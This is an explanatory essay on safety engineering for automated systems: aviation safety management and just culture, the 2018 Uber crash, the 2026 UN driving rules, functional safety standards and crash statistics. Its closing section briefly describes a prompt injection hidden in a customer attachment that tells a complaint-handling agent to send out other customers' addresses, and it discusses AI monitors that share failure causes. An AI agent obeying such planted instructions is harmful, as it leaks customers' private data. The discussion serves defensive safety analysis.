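Suppose a first officer called Mara uses a tablet to work out how much thrust her plane needs for take-off. Airliners often use less than full thrust on long runways to reduce engine wear. After an update, the tablet keeps the previous flight's runway instead of clearing it, and Mara almost accepts a setting meant for a 3,500-metre runway when hers is only 2,200 metres long. She notices the error, corrects it and takes off normally. No one else would ever have heard about it, but she files a report that evening.

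An analyst in the safety office logs the report, removes her name and looks for similar events. The airline's aircraft record flight data, so he searches the last 9,000 take-offs and finds three in which the crew had set too little thrust for the runway. All three planes took off safely, and none of the crews had noticed the mistake.

The safety office then rates the risk. A crash is unlikely but would probably kill people, so the analyst enters "remote" for likelihood and "catastrophic" for severity, a combination that ICAO's sample table classes as intolerable. A colleague objects that both pilots check the figure, so if each misses a wrong runway once in 100 times, both will miss it only once in 10,000. This is correct if their mistakes are independent. But the pilots are looking at the same pre-filled screen in the same hurry, and if whatever misleads one always misleads the other, both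 will miss it once in 100 times. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that multiply small probabilities like these and then ignore the risk.

The safety manager proposes that one pilot read the runway aloud from the sign outside while the other compares it with the tablet. The head of operations objects because this would add a minute to every departure. Neither can overrule the other, so they take the question to the accountable executive, who from then on can't say she didn't know about the problem. She accepts the delay and pays the tablet's supplier to change the software.

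Two months later, observers ride along on a sample of flights and find that crews skip the reading on about one departure in five, mostly when they are late and a mistake is most likely. The supplier delivers a new version of the software, which shows no thrust setting until each pilot has entered the runway separately. Because the last update caused the problem, the airline tests this one before installing it. It then rewrites the manual, adds the case to its training and tells Mara what came of her report. It may also tell other airlines that use the same software, but Mara's report improves safety at her own airline either way.

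### Just culture

By filing the report, Mara also admitted that she had nearly set the wrong thrust. If the airline punished pilots for such mistakes, she would have been foolish to file it, and the analyst would have had no reason to search the flight data.

Aviation's answer is called just culture. Under a 2014 EU regulation on reporting aviation incidents, this means that people are not punished for acts and decisions that fit their training and experience, but can still be punished for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. One common test asks whether another person with the same training might well have done the same thing in the same situation. Other crews had made Mara's mistake without noticing, so punishing her would achieve little. A pilot who flew drunk would fail the test, regardless of what he reported afterwards.

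Protection seems to increase reporting. After Denmark passed a law in 2001 that shielded aviation staff who reported their own mistakes, the number of reports from its air traffic controllers rose from a few dozen a year at most to several hundred. The Danish authorities learned of many more things they could fix, though this doesn't prove that flying became safer.

Protecting staff who make ordinary mistakes has a drawback when somebody gets hurt. If Mara's plane had run off the runway and killed a passenger, his family would want to know who was responsible, and they would not be satisfied to hear that she had made an ordinary mistake and would return to work after a course. Prosecutors and courts are not bound by the airline's policy and may regard as criminal a mistake that Mara's colleagues consider ordinary. Whoever decides whether a mistake was ordinary or grossly negligent has a good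 deal of power, and an airline that decides for itself might excuse its managers while finding its pilots grossly negligent.

Still, just culture conflicts with responsibility less than it seems to. It limits blame for the person who reports a problem, but superiors who read her report can no longer claim they didn't know, and the file records who read it.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. It was almost ten at night, and she was pushing a bicycle across a wide road with street lighting. According to Streetsblog (2019), the nearest crosswalk was 360 feet away, but pedestrians had used the same stretch before. Uber had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system, which was in control at the time. The safety driver had been operating the vehicle for about 19 minutes.

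The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The times below come from those findings, parts of which Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot* also report.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
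| 5.6 | The sensors detected Herzberg |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The software repeatedly changed its label for her, between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.5 | It took her for a stationary object partly in the lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It identified a bicycle on a collision course, then held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It began to slow the car gently and sounded an alarm |
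| Less than 0.1 | The safety driver took hold of the wheel; she braked only after the impact |

Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its label for the pedestrian, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path.

The sensors had detected her in plenty of time. At a little over 40 miles an hour, or roughly 19 metres a second, the car was about 106 metres away at the first detection. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard but possible on a dry road, it would have stopped within

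19² / (2 × 7) ≈ 26 metres.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 23 metres away and could no longer stop in time. But with full braking from that moment, it would have hit her at about 15 miles an hour instead of nearly 40, and she might well have lived.

The car didn't brake because Uber had disabled its own emergency braking and steering, which behaved erratically, and had added a one-second delay to avoid stopping for false alarms. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off whenever the computer was driving. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test vehicle from two to one. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise still used two. Uber had reasons for some of these decisions, but together they meant that only one person could stop the car in an emergency, and Fortune reported that she was watching a video on her phone.

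The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risk inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about their tendency to become complacent. It attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture. The division that ran the tests had no formal safety plan or separate safety department. Uber's managers could have checked on drivers through cameras inside the cars, but they rarely did.

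The Information reported in December 2018 that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, had emailed senior colleagues five days before the crash to warn that test cars were often damaged in collisions and that some of the drivers lacked proper training. Nobody can know whether Uber would have acted within five days under a better system, but it had no procedure that required anyone to assess the warning and no accountable executive who had to decide how to respond. Assessing the change from two drivers to one would have been a better opportunity to prevent the crash, because the assessment would have had to list which other safeguards were already switched off.

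In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County attorney who reviewed the case, announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors in another county charged the safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

Just culture would probably not have protected the operator, because watching a video while supervising a two-tonne test vehicle is hard to describe as an ordinary mistake. Uber's failings were harder to prosecute, since lacking a safety department is not obviously an offence. The NTSB, which was free to examine the organisation, recommended that Uber complete a safety management system with the same four components that aviation uses. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and begun to brake more than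 four seconds before the impact.

The NTSB also recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, require a safety assessment from every company that tests such vehicles on public roads. NHTSA (2020) left the assessments voluntary in its reply the following March.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems, and a safety management system is one of their main requirements. Delegates voted on two nearly identical texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, which allows a vehicle approved in one country to be sold in the others without further checks. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China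 but does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date roughly one month after the vote, while an official told AFP, in a story carried by The Korea Herald, that he expected January 2027. Under the treaty notice for Regulation No. 185, dated 30 July 2026, governments have six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will come into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them, or at least 13 countries, object. That seems unlikely, since no country voted against it. The global text has formally existed since the vote, but it does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into its own law.

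A manufacturer will have to run a safety management system from the first design work until the last vehicle is out of service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the draft, mentions periodic internal and external audits. Proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, would have officials check that the safety policy sets objectives, acknowledges the risks of the work, describes who governs safety, and explains how the company engages its staff in a culture of safety. Inspectors can easily confirm that a document covers these points, but it is much harder for them to find out whether the company would thank an engineer who delayed a release.

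The manufacturer must also show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, using a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. After the vehicles go on sale, the manufacturer must keep monitoring them, investigate safety-related events and report those events to the authorities. This monitoring corresponds to an airline's assurance work. Each vehicle needs a data recorder, protected against tampering, so that investigators can reconstruct what the system did.

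Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A fixed test would have limited value. Uber's car, for example, might have passed one with a pedestrian at a crosswalk.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the main trade group of the US car industry, supported the global text but had many objections to the draft. It complained that the text does not specify how often audits take place or what qualifications auditors need, and that regulating a company's processes does not guarantee any minimum level of safety. The complaint about audits matters to the public too, because auditors who don't understand the software could miss problems and still reassure people that it is safe.

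It also considered the reporting rules too broad. The draft counts an event as significant if somebody needs medical attention, which could include a passenger who buys a bandage, or if a vehicle needs towing, which might be due to a minor sensor fault. Experience in aviation suggests treating this objection with caution. Mara's near miss hurt nobody and damaged nothing, but it was more useful to the airline than most accidents would have been. Too many trivial reports could overwhelm an authority with a small staff, but sorting them by computer would be easier than recovering events that nobody had reported.

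The Alliance raises another worry, similar to Mara's, that the safety case, audit files and reports will give lawyers who sue a manufacturer an enormous amount of evidence. It wants to prevent internal safety analyses from being used as admissions. A company that expects to see its hazard log in court may well record less in it. But the log may also be the only proof that executives knew about a danger and did nothing, which is what Herzberg's family would have wanted to find out. Aviation has had to balance the same interests, and Annex 19 includes legal guidance on protecting safety information. A reasonable rule might protect employees who file reports from punishment, while letting courts see what their superiors did after reading them.

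### As safe as a careful driver

The UN regulation requires safety at least equal to that of "a competent and careful human driver". The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on Britain's safety principles, points out that this is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless.

The difference can be large. Suppose that careful drivers cause one injury per million miles, and that careless or impaired drivers, who cover a tenth of all the miles, cause 11. The average is

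0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.0 injuries per million miles.

A car that merely matched the average would be twice as dangerous as a careful driver.

Good crash statistics may not settle the question, because nobody has a reliable figure for careful drivers. Crash records don't separate them from other drivers. The department cites Waymo research that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 56.7 million miles. If serious injuries followed the pattern in the example, Waymo's rate would be 0.3, well below the careful driver's. But if careful drivers had only a tenth as many crashes as the average driver, the same record would fall short of the standard.

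Observing people as they drive can provide better evidence. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes studies in which expert assessors rate drivers during real journeys. Researchers can then work out what the experts find acceptable, such as a range of distances to the car in front. According to the paper, covering Europe's many situations and driving cultures would require far more of this work. The proposed UN guidance lets each manufacturer choose how to define a careful driver. The manufacturer may model a reference driver or list the behaviour of a good one, and must explain its choice. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard using different definitions. The Alliance would rather rely on the absence of "unreasonable risk" until researchers can measure careful driving, although this phrase is no more exact unless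 somebody defines it.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable transport services and situations. This definition alone could permit a vehicle that only matches an ordinary driver, but the regulation also directs manufacturers to consider, where available, data on "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" when they set their targets. Comparing the vehicle with those driven by professional bus or taxi drivers might also be stricter than comparing it with those driven by all motorists.

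| | EU regulation, as adopted in 2022 | UN rules of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Fully automated, on set areas or routes or for valet parking | Cars, vans, buses, lorries and some light vehicles with automated driving systems |
| Human benchmark | No more risk than comparable manual driving | At least the level of a competent and careful driver |
| Numerical limits | Some, such as how sharply a car should brake when it stops for safety | Mostly general requirements, without numerical thresholds |
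| Safety management | Required of the manufacturer | Required and audited |
| Data recording | 17 listed kinds of event, each with the software version | A protected recorder for safety-related data |

The EU regulation also sets rules on some questions that statistics can't answer. If a death is unavoidable, for example, the system may not choose between people by their personal characteristics, and it may not put passengers' lives above those of people outside the vehicle.

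Countries will use the UN rules differently. Britain expects to check vehicles against them before it authorises any, and prefers to keep its own standard in line with them. China is drafting mandatory national standards that build on the UN text, with more detailed technical requirements and measures against misuse, as Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports. The United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires specific, objective standards, so Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations.

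### What carries over from aviation

The basic structure of an aviation safety management system also works well for driverless cars. A developer can appoint an accountable executive, assess a change before making it and reward people for reporting bad news. Nothing about the software prevents this, and airline inspectors would have recognised the kinds of failures Uber had in Tempe.

Aviation's record is weaker evidence for safety management systems than it may seem. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) credits organised risk management with part of the dramatic safety improvements in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. But flying had been getting safer for decades before 2013, as engines, navigation and training all improved. Safety management was added to industries that already had detailed technical standards,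 so it is difficult to say how much it would have achieved without them.

Driverless cars have less of this technical foundation than aircraft do. An aircraft designer can calculate how much load a wing will bear, but Touzet and colleagues observe that developers of advanced AI have no comparable blueprint of a trained system. They recommend combining estimates of probability with firm guarantees against the worst events, as other dangerous industries do, but think AI can't yet provide strong guarantees. If an audit of a carmaker's procedures misses a fault, there may be no strict technical test to catch it.

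Driverless cars can also change much faster than aircraft. An airline can study an aircraft type for years while its design remains largely the same, but a developer can send new software to every car overnight. If an update introduces a fault that occurs once in a million trips, a fleet that makes 500,000 trips a week will encounter it about once every two weeks. If the company updates the software weekly, there is about a 61% chance that the next version will arrive before the fault has occurred even once. The EU's requirement to record the software version with each event helps investigators match a failure to its update, but only after the failure has happened. To benefit from past experience, a developer has to test each change against it or make fewer changes.

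A driverless taxi has nobody on board like Mara, who recognised a danger that no alarm had been set to detect and was going to be on the plane if it crashed. A vehicle's recorder saves the kinds of event that somebody listed in advance, so it may record nothing unusual when a taxi passes a child much too closely without braking hard or hitting anything. Passengers, remote staff, mechanics and police officers can report some of these events, so companies need a way to receive their reports and someone who is required to read them. Just culture still matters for the engineers, who may know about a weakness months before it affects any car.

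Finally, airlines learned to share safety information with competitors, partly because of a crash that sharing might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The US aviation regulator then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, has collected the reports, removed the names and published their lessons.

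The UN rules require a manufacturer to report to the authorities, but not to its rivals. If one company discovers that its cars mistake one kind of roadworks barrier for an open lane, the others will find out only if the company chooses to tell them or an authority warns them. The company has commercial reasons to keep quiet, since the details may reveal how its software works. The Alliance has already asked for strict limits on who may see such information. The open questions listed by Touzet and colleagues include who should audit AI developers and how they should share the results.

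## Technical safety standards and the proof that a machine is safe enough

Technical safety standards contain detailed rules for designing, testing and documenting a product. Engineers consult them on questions that an audit of a company's procedures does not answer, such as how often a product's brakes may fail. Following a standard is usually voluntary, although a law or a contract can make it compulsory.

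### Functional safety

Engineers use the term functional safety for protection that depends on a control system working correctly. For example, a light beam that switches off a factory machine when someone steps through it protects people only if the electronics work, whereas a fence around the machine protects them just by being there.

The general standard for showing that a machine is safe enough is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission began publishing in 1998. Engineers identify a hazard and decide how often they could tolerate the resulting harm. They then calculate how reliable the protective function must be and design it to meet that target. The standard groups these reliability targets into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, also expresses each level's limits as hours per failure.

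| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At most one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours (114 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours (1,140 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours (11,400 years) |

These limits apply to functions that have to act more than once a year. For functions that act less often, the standard limits the chance of failure each time they are needed. At SIL 1, that chance must be below one in ten.

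Suppose a company has 1,000 delivery robots, and each spends 3,000 hours a year on the pavement, so the fleet runs for 3 million hours a year. The hazard is that a robot's emergency stop fails and it drives into somebody. The company decides that it can tolerate one serious injury of this kind every ten years, or one in 30 million hours. If one failure in ten would seriously injure someone, the stop may fail dangerously at a rate of

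10 / 30,000,000 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

which is in the range for SIL 2. The stop consists of a laser scanner, a controller and a switch that cuts power to the motor. All three have to work, so their failure rates add up, as Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains. If the rates are 1.0, 0.5 and 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ and the design is just good enough. But if the company expands to 10,000 robots and still wants no more than one injury in ten years, the limit falls to 3.3 × 10⁻⁸. That requires SIL 3, and the same robots no longer pass.

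Failure rates like these describe parts that wear out or break at random. Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in it is there from the start and causes a failure whenever certain inputs trigger it. IEC 61508 therefore deals with software mainly by prescribing how people should write, review and test it, with stricter methods at higher levels. A third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), will add requirements for repeating old tests after a change. These methods assume that somebody has written down what the software should do and can compare the code with it. Nobody can check the weights of a neural network this way, a difficulty Matthias pointed out in 2004.

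### Cars that do harm without breaking

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. These ratings determine a level from A, the least demanding, to D, the most demanding. A driverless car has no driver to avoid the harm, so some hazards that would get a low level in an ordinary car need a higher one.

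The standard covers malfunctions, such as a camera going dark, but not how well a system performs when nothing is wrong with it. For example, it does not cover software that mistakes a white lorry for the sky while the camera works perfectly. The draft of the next edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* keeps this limit.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) fills this gap. It covers harm caused by an incomplete specification or by technology that isn't good enough for the task. For example, the specification of the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg was incomplete because its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and remote staff whose input can affect the vehicle's decisions. It excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse.

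Under ISO 21448, a company has to deal with the dangerous situations it knows about and search for those it doesn't. Knowing when to stop searching is hard, because finding no new dangers in a month of driving may mean that few are left or that the company drove the same easy streets every day.

ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on the automated driving system as a whole, from design to monitoring after launch. According to BSI, the British standards body, it applies to systems at levels 3 and 4. A level 3 system drives itself but may require a human to take over, while a level 4 system needs no human within its operational design domain. The document exempts systems already in operation or development before its publication, including the driverless taxis then carrying passengers.

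ISO/PAS 8800 deals with components that learn from data. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a shift of attention from the code to the data and tools. This makes sense, because nobody will discover by reading the code that the training images include hardly any wheelchair users. The paper also criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that this has not happened for level 3 systems.

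It is difficult to estimate how often a car will hit someone from its network's error rate per image, because errors in successive images may not be independent. Suppose the network examines ten images a second and misses a pedestrian in 1% of them. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing her for two seconds would be 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if her grey coat looks like the wall behind her, the network may miss her in all 20 images.

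*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes running a separate monitor alongside the AI component. The monitor detects when the component has failed without an error message and puts the vehicle into a safe state, so engineers could base much of their safety argument on the monitor instead of the AI component. This works only for failures the monitor can detect, and a woman in a grey coat may be as hard for the monitor to detect as for the AI component.

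### Keeping the AI away from the emergency stop

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, applies beyond cars. It distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that guards equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. As a technical report, it offers guidance but doesn't set requirements.

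*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies the report to ships that refuel with hydrogen. An AI system uses the first ten seconds of sensor readings to estimate how fast hydrogen is leaking, then predicts where the gas will spread. Operators see the forecast, and an independent system built on conventional logic shuts everything down in an emergency. The researchers had data from only 32 tests, of which 22 were physical experiments in a channel 5.8 metres long and 10 were simulations. That would be far too little data for an AI system that had to trigger the shutdown itself. Because the shutdown system is independent, a bad forecast can't prevent a shutdown, though it could still mislead an operator who trusts it.

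The paper also discusses whether AI could qualify as "proven in use", a way of approving a component based on its record. The record must document the conditions of use and show a low enough rate of dangerous failures, and the company must show that any differences in the new conditions won't introduce dangerous faults. This remains an open question for AI. A barrier that worked for ten years in one car park will probably work in the next, but a neural network may fail there because the lighting is different.

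### Robots that fall over

The main standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, whose first part ISO revised in 2025. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the changes include a division of robots into two classes, a test of the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert, and cybersecurity requirements. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes service robots that the public can approach, so it doesn't apply to a delivery robot on a pavement.

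Cutting the power makes most factory robots safe, but a humanoid robot needs power to stay upright. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some weigh nearly 200 pounds and could fall and crush a person. One German company says its robot will try to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapse onto itself. ISO's new standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will cover self-balancing robots, but only in workplaces closed to the public.

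Manufacturers are building humanoid robots without waiting for it. China made more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The proposed ethics standard would limit emotional dependence on robots and protect users' privacy, but those measures would not protect someone standing next to a robot when its knee fails.

Many of these documents will change soon. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely date for the third edition of IEC 61508, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes a successor to TR 5469 that will contain requirements.

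| Document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition current; voting on the software part of the third edition closed on 13 November |
| ISO 26262 | 2018 edition current; ISO opened a 12-week vote on a draft of Part 8 on 14 October |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 edition current; ISO had a working draft of the next edition in July |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Published in 2025 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 |
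| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024; comments on Part 3 of its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, closed in April |
| ISO 10218-1 | New edition published in February 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1, for self-balancing robots | Committee draft; publication expected by mid-2028 |

### A safety case for a delivery robot

A company that follows several standards still has to explain why its machine is safe in a particular place. It does this in a safety case, a set of claims with evidence and arguments for why the evidence supports each one. The delivery robot company's main claim might be: "The robot poses no unreasonable risk to people on the pavements of this district, in dry weather, at up to 6 km/h." It could support the claim as follows.

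| Supporting claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can stop in time | It needs about 1.4 metres to stop, and the scanner reacts at 2 metres | Braking tests on every type of paving in the district |
| The emergency stop rarely fails | The failure rates of its parts add up to less than the limit | Manufacturers' failure data; inspection of the wiring |
| The scanner detects people | The test encounters resemble those on the street | 3,000 staged encounters without a miss |
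| The robot stays within its conditions | It can't leave the map, and it returns when it rains | Tests at the boundary and under sprinklers |
| The company will hear about problems | Staff read every report of contact or a sudden stop | Records from a trial, including what staff changed |

The stopping distance comes from a short calculation. At 6 km/h the robot covers 1.67 metres a second. If it takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs

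1.67 × 0.3 + 1.67² / (2 × 1.5) ≈ 1.4 metres.

Suppose a reviewer notices that the scanner's beam is 25 centimetres above the ground and that nobody was lying down in any of the staged encounters. The 3,000 results are still correct, but they no longer support the claim, because a person who has fallen on the pavement may be below the beam. The company has to lower the beam and repeat the tests. The reviewer may also ask what happens after the robot stops, because the case does not cover the possibility that it could force a wheelchair user off a narrow pavement and into the road.

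UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases of this kind. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the current edition, which covers autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The safety case must address topics including risk analysis, testing, the reliability of software tools, data integrity and how the machine interacts with people who aren't driving it. The standard also has long lists of prompts, which are things the company should consider. A prompt about unusual postures might have revealed the problem with the beam.

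UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and UL expects companies to add their own items to the lists. UL notes that the standard sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk. Two companies could therefore follow it equally well and still put machines on the street that differ greatly in safety.

A company shows that it conforms to the standard through a self-audit and an independent assessment, but the assessor can be one of its own employees, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. An employee may know the machine better than any outsider, but she may also hesitate to ask for another six months of tests if she knows how much money the company would lose.

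In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its recent safety case had missed the danger. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the beginning that the aircraft was safe, because the type had been flying for over 30 years, and had looked for evidence to confirm this. A reviewer whose job is to find a way for the delivery robot to hurt someone would be more useful than one who checks that every box in the table is filled in.

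### Proof by driving

A run of 3,000 staged encounters without a miss shows with 95% confidence only that the scanner misses fewer than one person in 1,000. If it misses people at a rate *r*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent encounters is about e⁻ʳⁿ, which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. If a robot passes 200 people a day at close range, its scanner could still miss one every five days. Most misses would be harmless because the robot normally steers around people, but the company needs evidence about the steering too.

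Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans then suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse than this, a company whose cars have killed nobody needs about

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that of human drivers would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

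More recent death rates hardly change the answer. NHTSA estimated 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, which gives 250 million miles, and 1.06 for the first half of 2025, which gives 283 million.

The calculation assumes that the cars stay the same, so a company can count miles driven before a software update only if it can show that the update made nothing worse. The calculation also leaves out everything engineers know about why the cars are safe. A company with good braking test results and a record of few minor crashes has reason for confidence long before 275 million miles, though it is hard to say how much confidence is justified.

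### Crash records and the human baseline

Waymo has the longest record of any driverless fleet in the United States. By September 2025 its cars had covered 127 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's *Safety Impact Hub*. Waymo calculated that its cars had about 80% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had on comparable roads, and about 90% fewer causing serious injury or death.

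These percentages depend on how many crashes human drivers have, which nobody knows exactly. Driverless car companies have to report even minor collisions, while two drivers who collide in a car park may exchange phone numbers and drive off. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes* (Blincoe et al., 2023) estimated that 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone are not reported to the police. Suppose that police records show 2.0 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and a driverless fleet has 0.8. The fleet looks 60% safer. Correcting for the missing 32% raises the human figure to 2.9, and the fleet then looks 73% safer. However, a national correction may not be right for San Francisco.

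The type of road also affects the comparison, because the national death rate includes rural highways, where crashes are often deadly, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets. Comparing its taxis with the national average would therefore make them look too safe on deaths and too dangerous on small collisions. Waymo uses human crash rates from the areas where it operates, which is much fairer, but a taxi may still spend more time than other cars on the busiest streets.

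Some of the benefit might come from Waymo's cars being new and well maintained, rather than from the automated driving system. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, tested this with insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent models, it still had 86% and 90% fewer. Newer cars therefore seem unlikely to explain a difference this large. Staff from Waymo and its insurance partner Swiss Re wrote the study, but insurers lose money if they misjudge claims.

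The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, an average fleet would average about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles and have a 25% chance of recording none, so even a record of no deaths would prove little. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the work on UL 4600, has long argued that the companies have not driven far enough to know whether they kill fewer people.

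Deciding which deaths to count is also difficult. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Attributing that death to Waymo seems unfair. But if the company leaves out crashes that others caused, it should do the same in the figures for human drivers, and police reports often don't settle who was at fault.

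Waymo's crash record is good evidence that its taxis injure far fewer people than human drivers would on the same kind of streets. It is less useful for finding particular dangers. A car that drives into a closed lane without hitting the road workers is not counted as a crash, although California considered this serious enough to bar Waymo from the state's freeways.

### Standards and a general-purpose agent

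Suppose a company wants to apply the same methods to a software agent that handles customer complaints by reading email, looking up orders, sending replies and paying refunds. The standards depend on someone being able to specify what the machine should do, but the company's instruction is something like "resolve the complaint fairly". If the agent refunds a customer who was probably lying, the engineers can't tell whether that is a malfunction, a poor specification or a generous decision.

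A delivery robot's operational design domain is limited to a district in dry weather. The company can limit the agent's tools in a similar way, but it can't limit what customers write. A customer might hide an instruction in an attachment telling the agent to send the last ten customers' addresses. Such attacks are routine for an agent that reads messages from strangers, but functional safety standards deal mainly with accidents. IEC leaves most requirements about malicious action to security standards, and ISO 21448 excludes cyberattacks.

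The agent's behaviour may also change when its supplier replaces the underlying model or when it receives new instructions. For example, an instruction that makes it more polite may also make it more likely to pay. Anyone claiming that the agent is proven in use would have to show that its past record still applies.

Failure rates per hour are also awkward to use for software, because it can act very fast. SIL 1, the least demanding level, allows at most 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. For an agent that takes 500 actions an hour, that means no more than one dangerous failure in 50 million actions. By the rule that Kalra and Paddock used, proving this would take 150 million actions without a dangerous failure.

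*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measures better suited to agents, including how often an agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation where it should, and whether people can interrupt it. The paper suggests using the results as evidence in functional safety analysis. A rate from a test still applies only to the tasks in that test. For example, an agent that handled 10,000 honest complaints without a mistake may handle a dishonest one badly.

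A company might add a second AI model to check the agent's actions, but the same document could mislead both models. If each model fails 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, both fail together about once in 900 times, rather than the once in 10,000 expected if their failures were independent. Engineers who use IEC 61508 already estimate the share of hardware failures that have a common cause, but nobody has a good way to estimate it in advance for two language models that learned from much the same text.

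### Safety cases for AI agents

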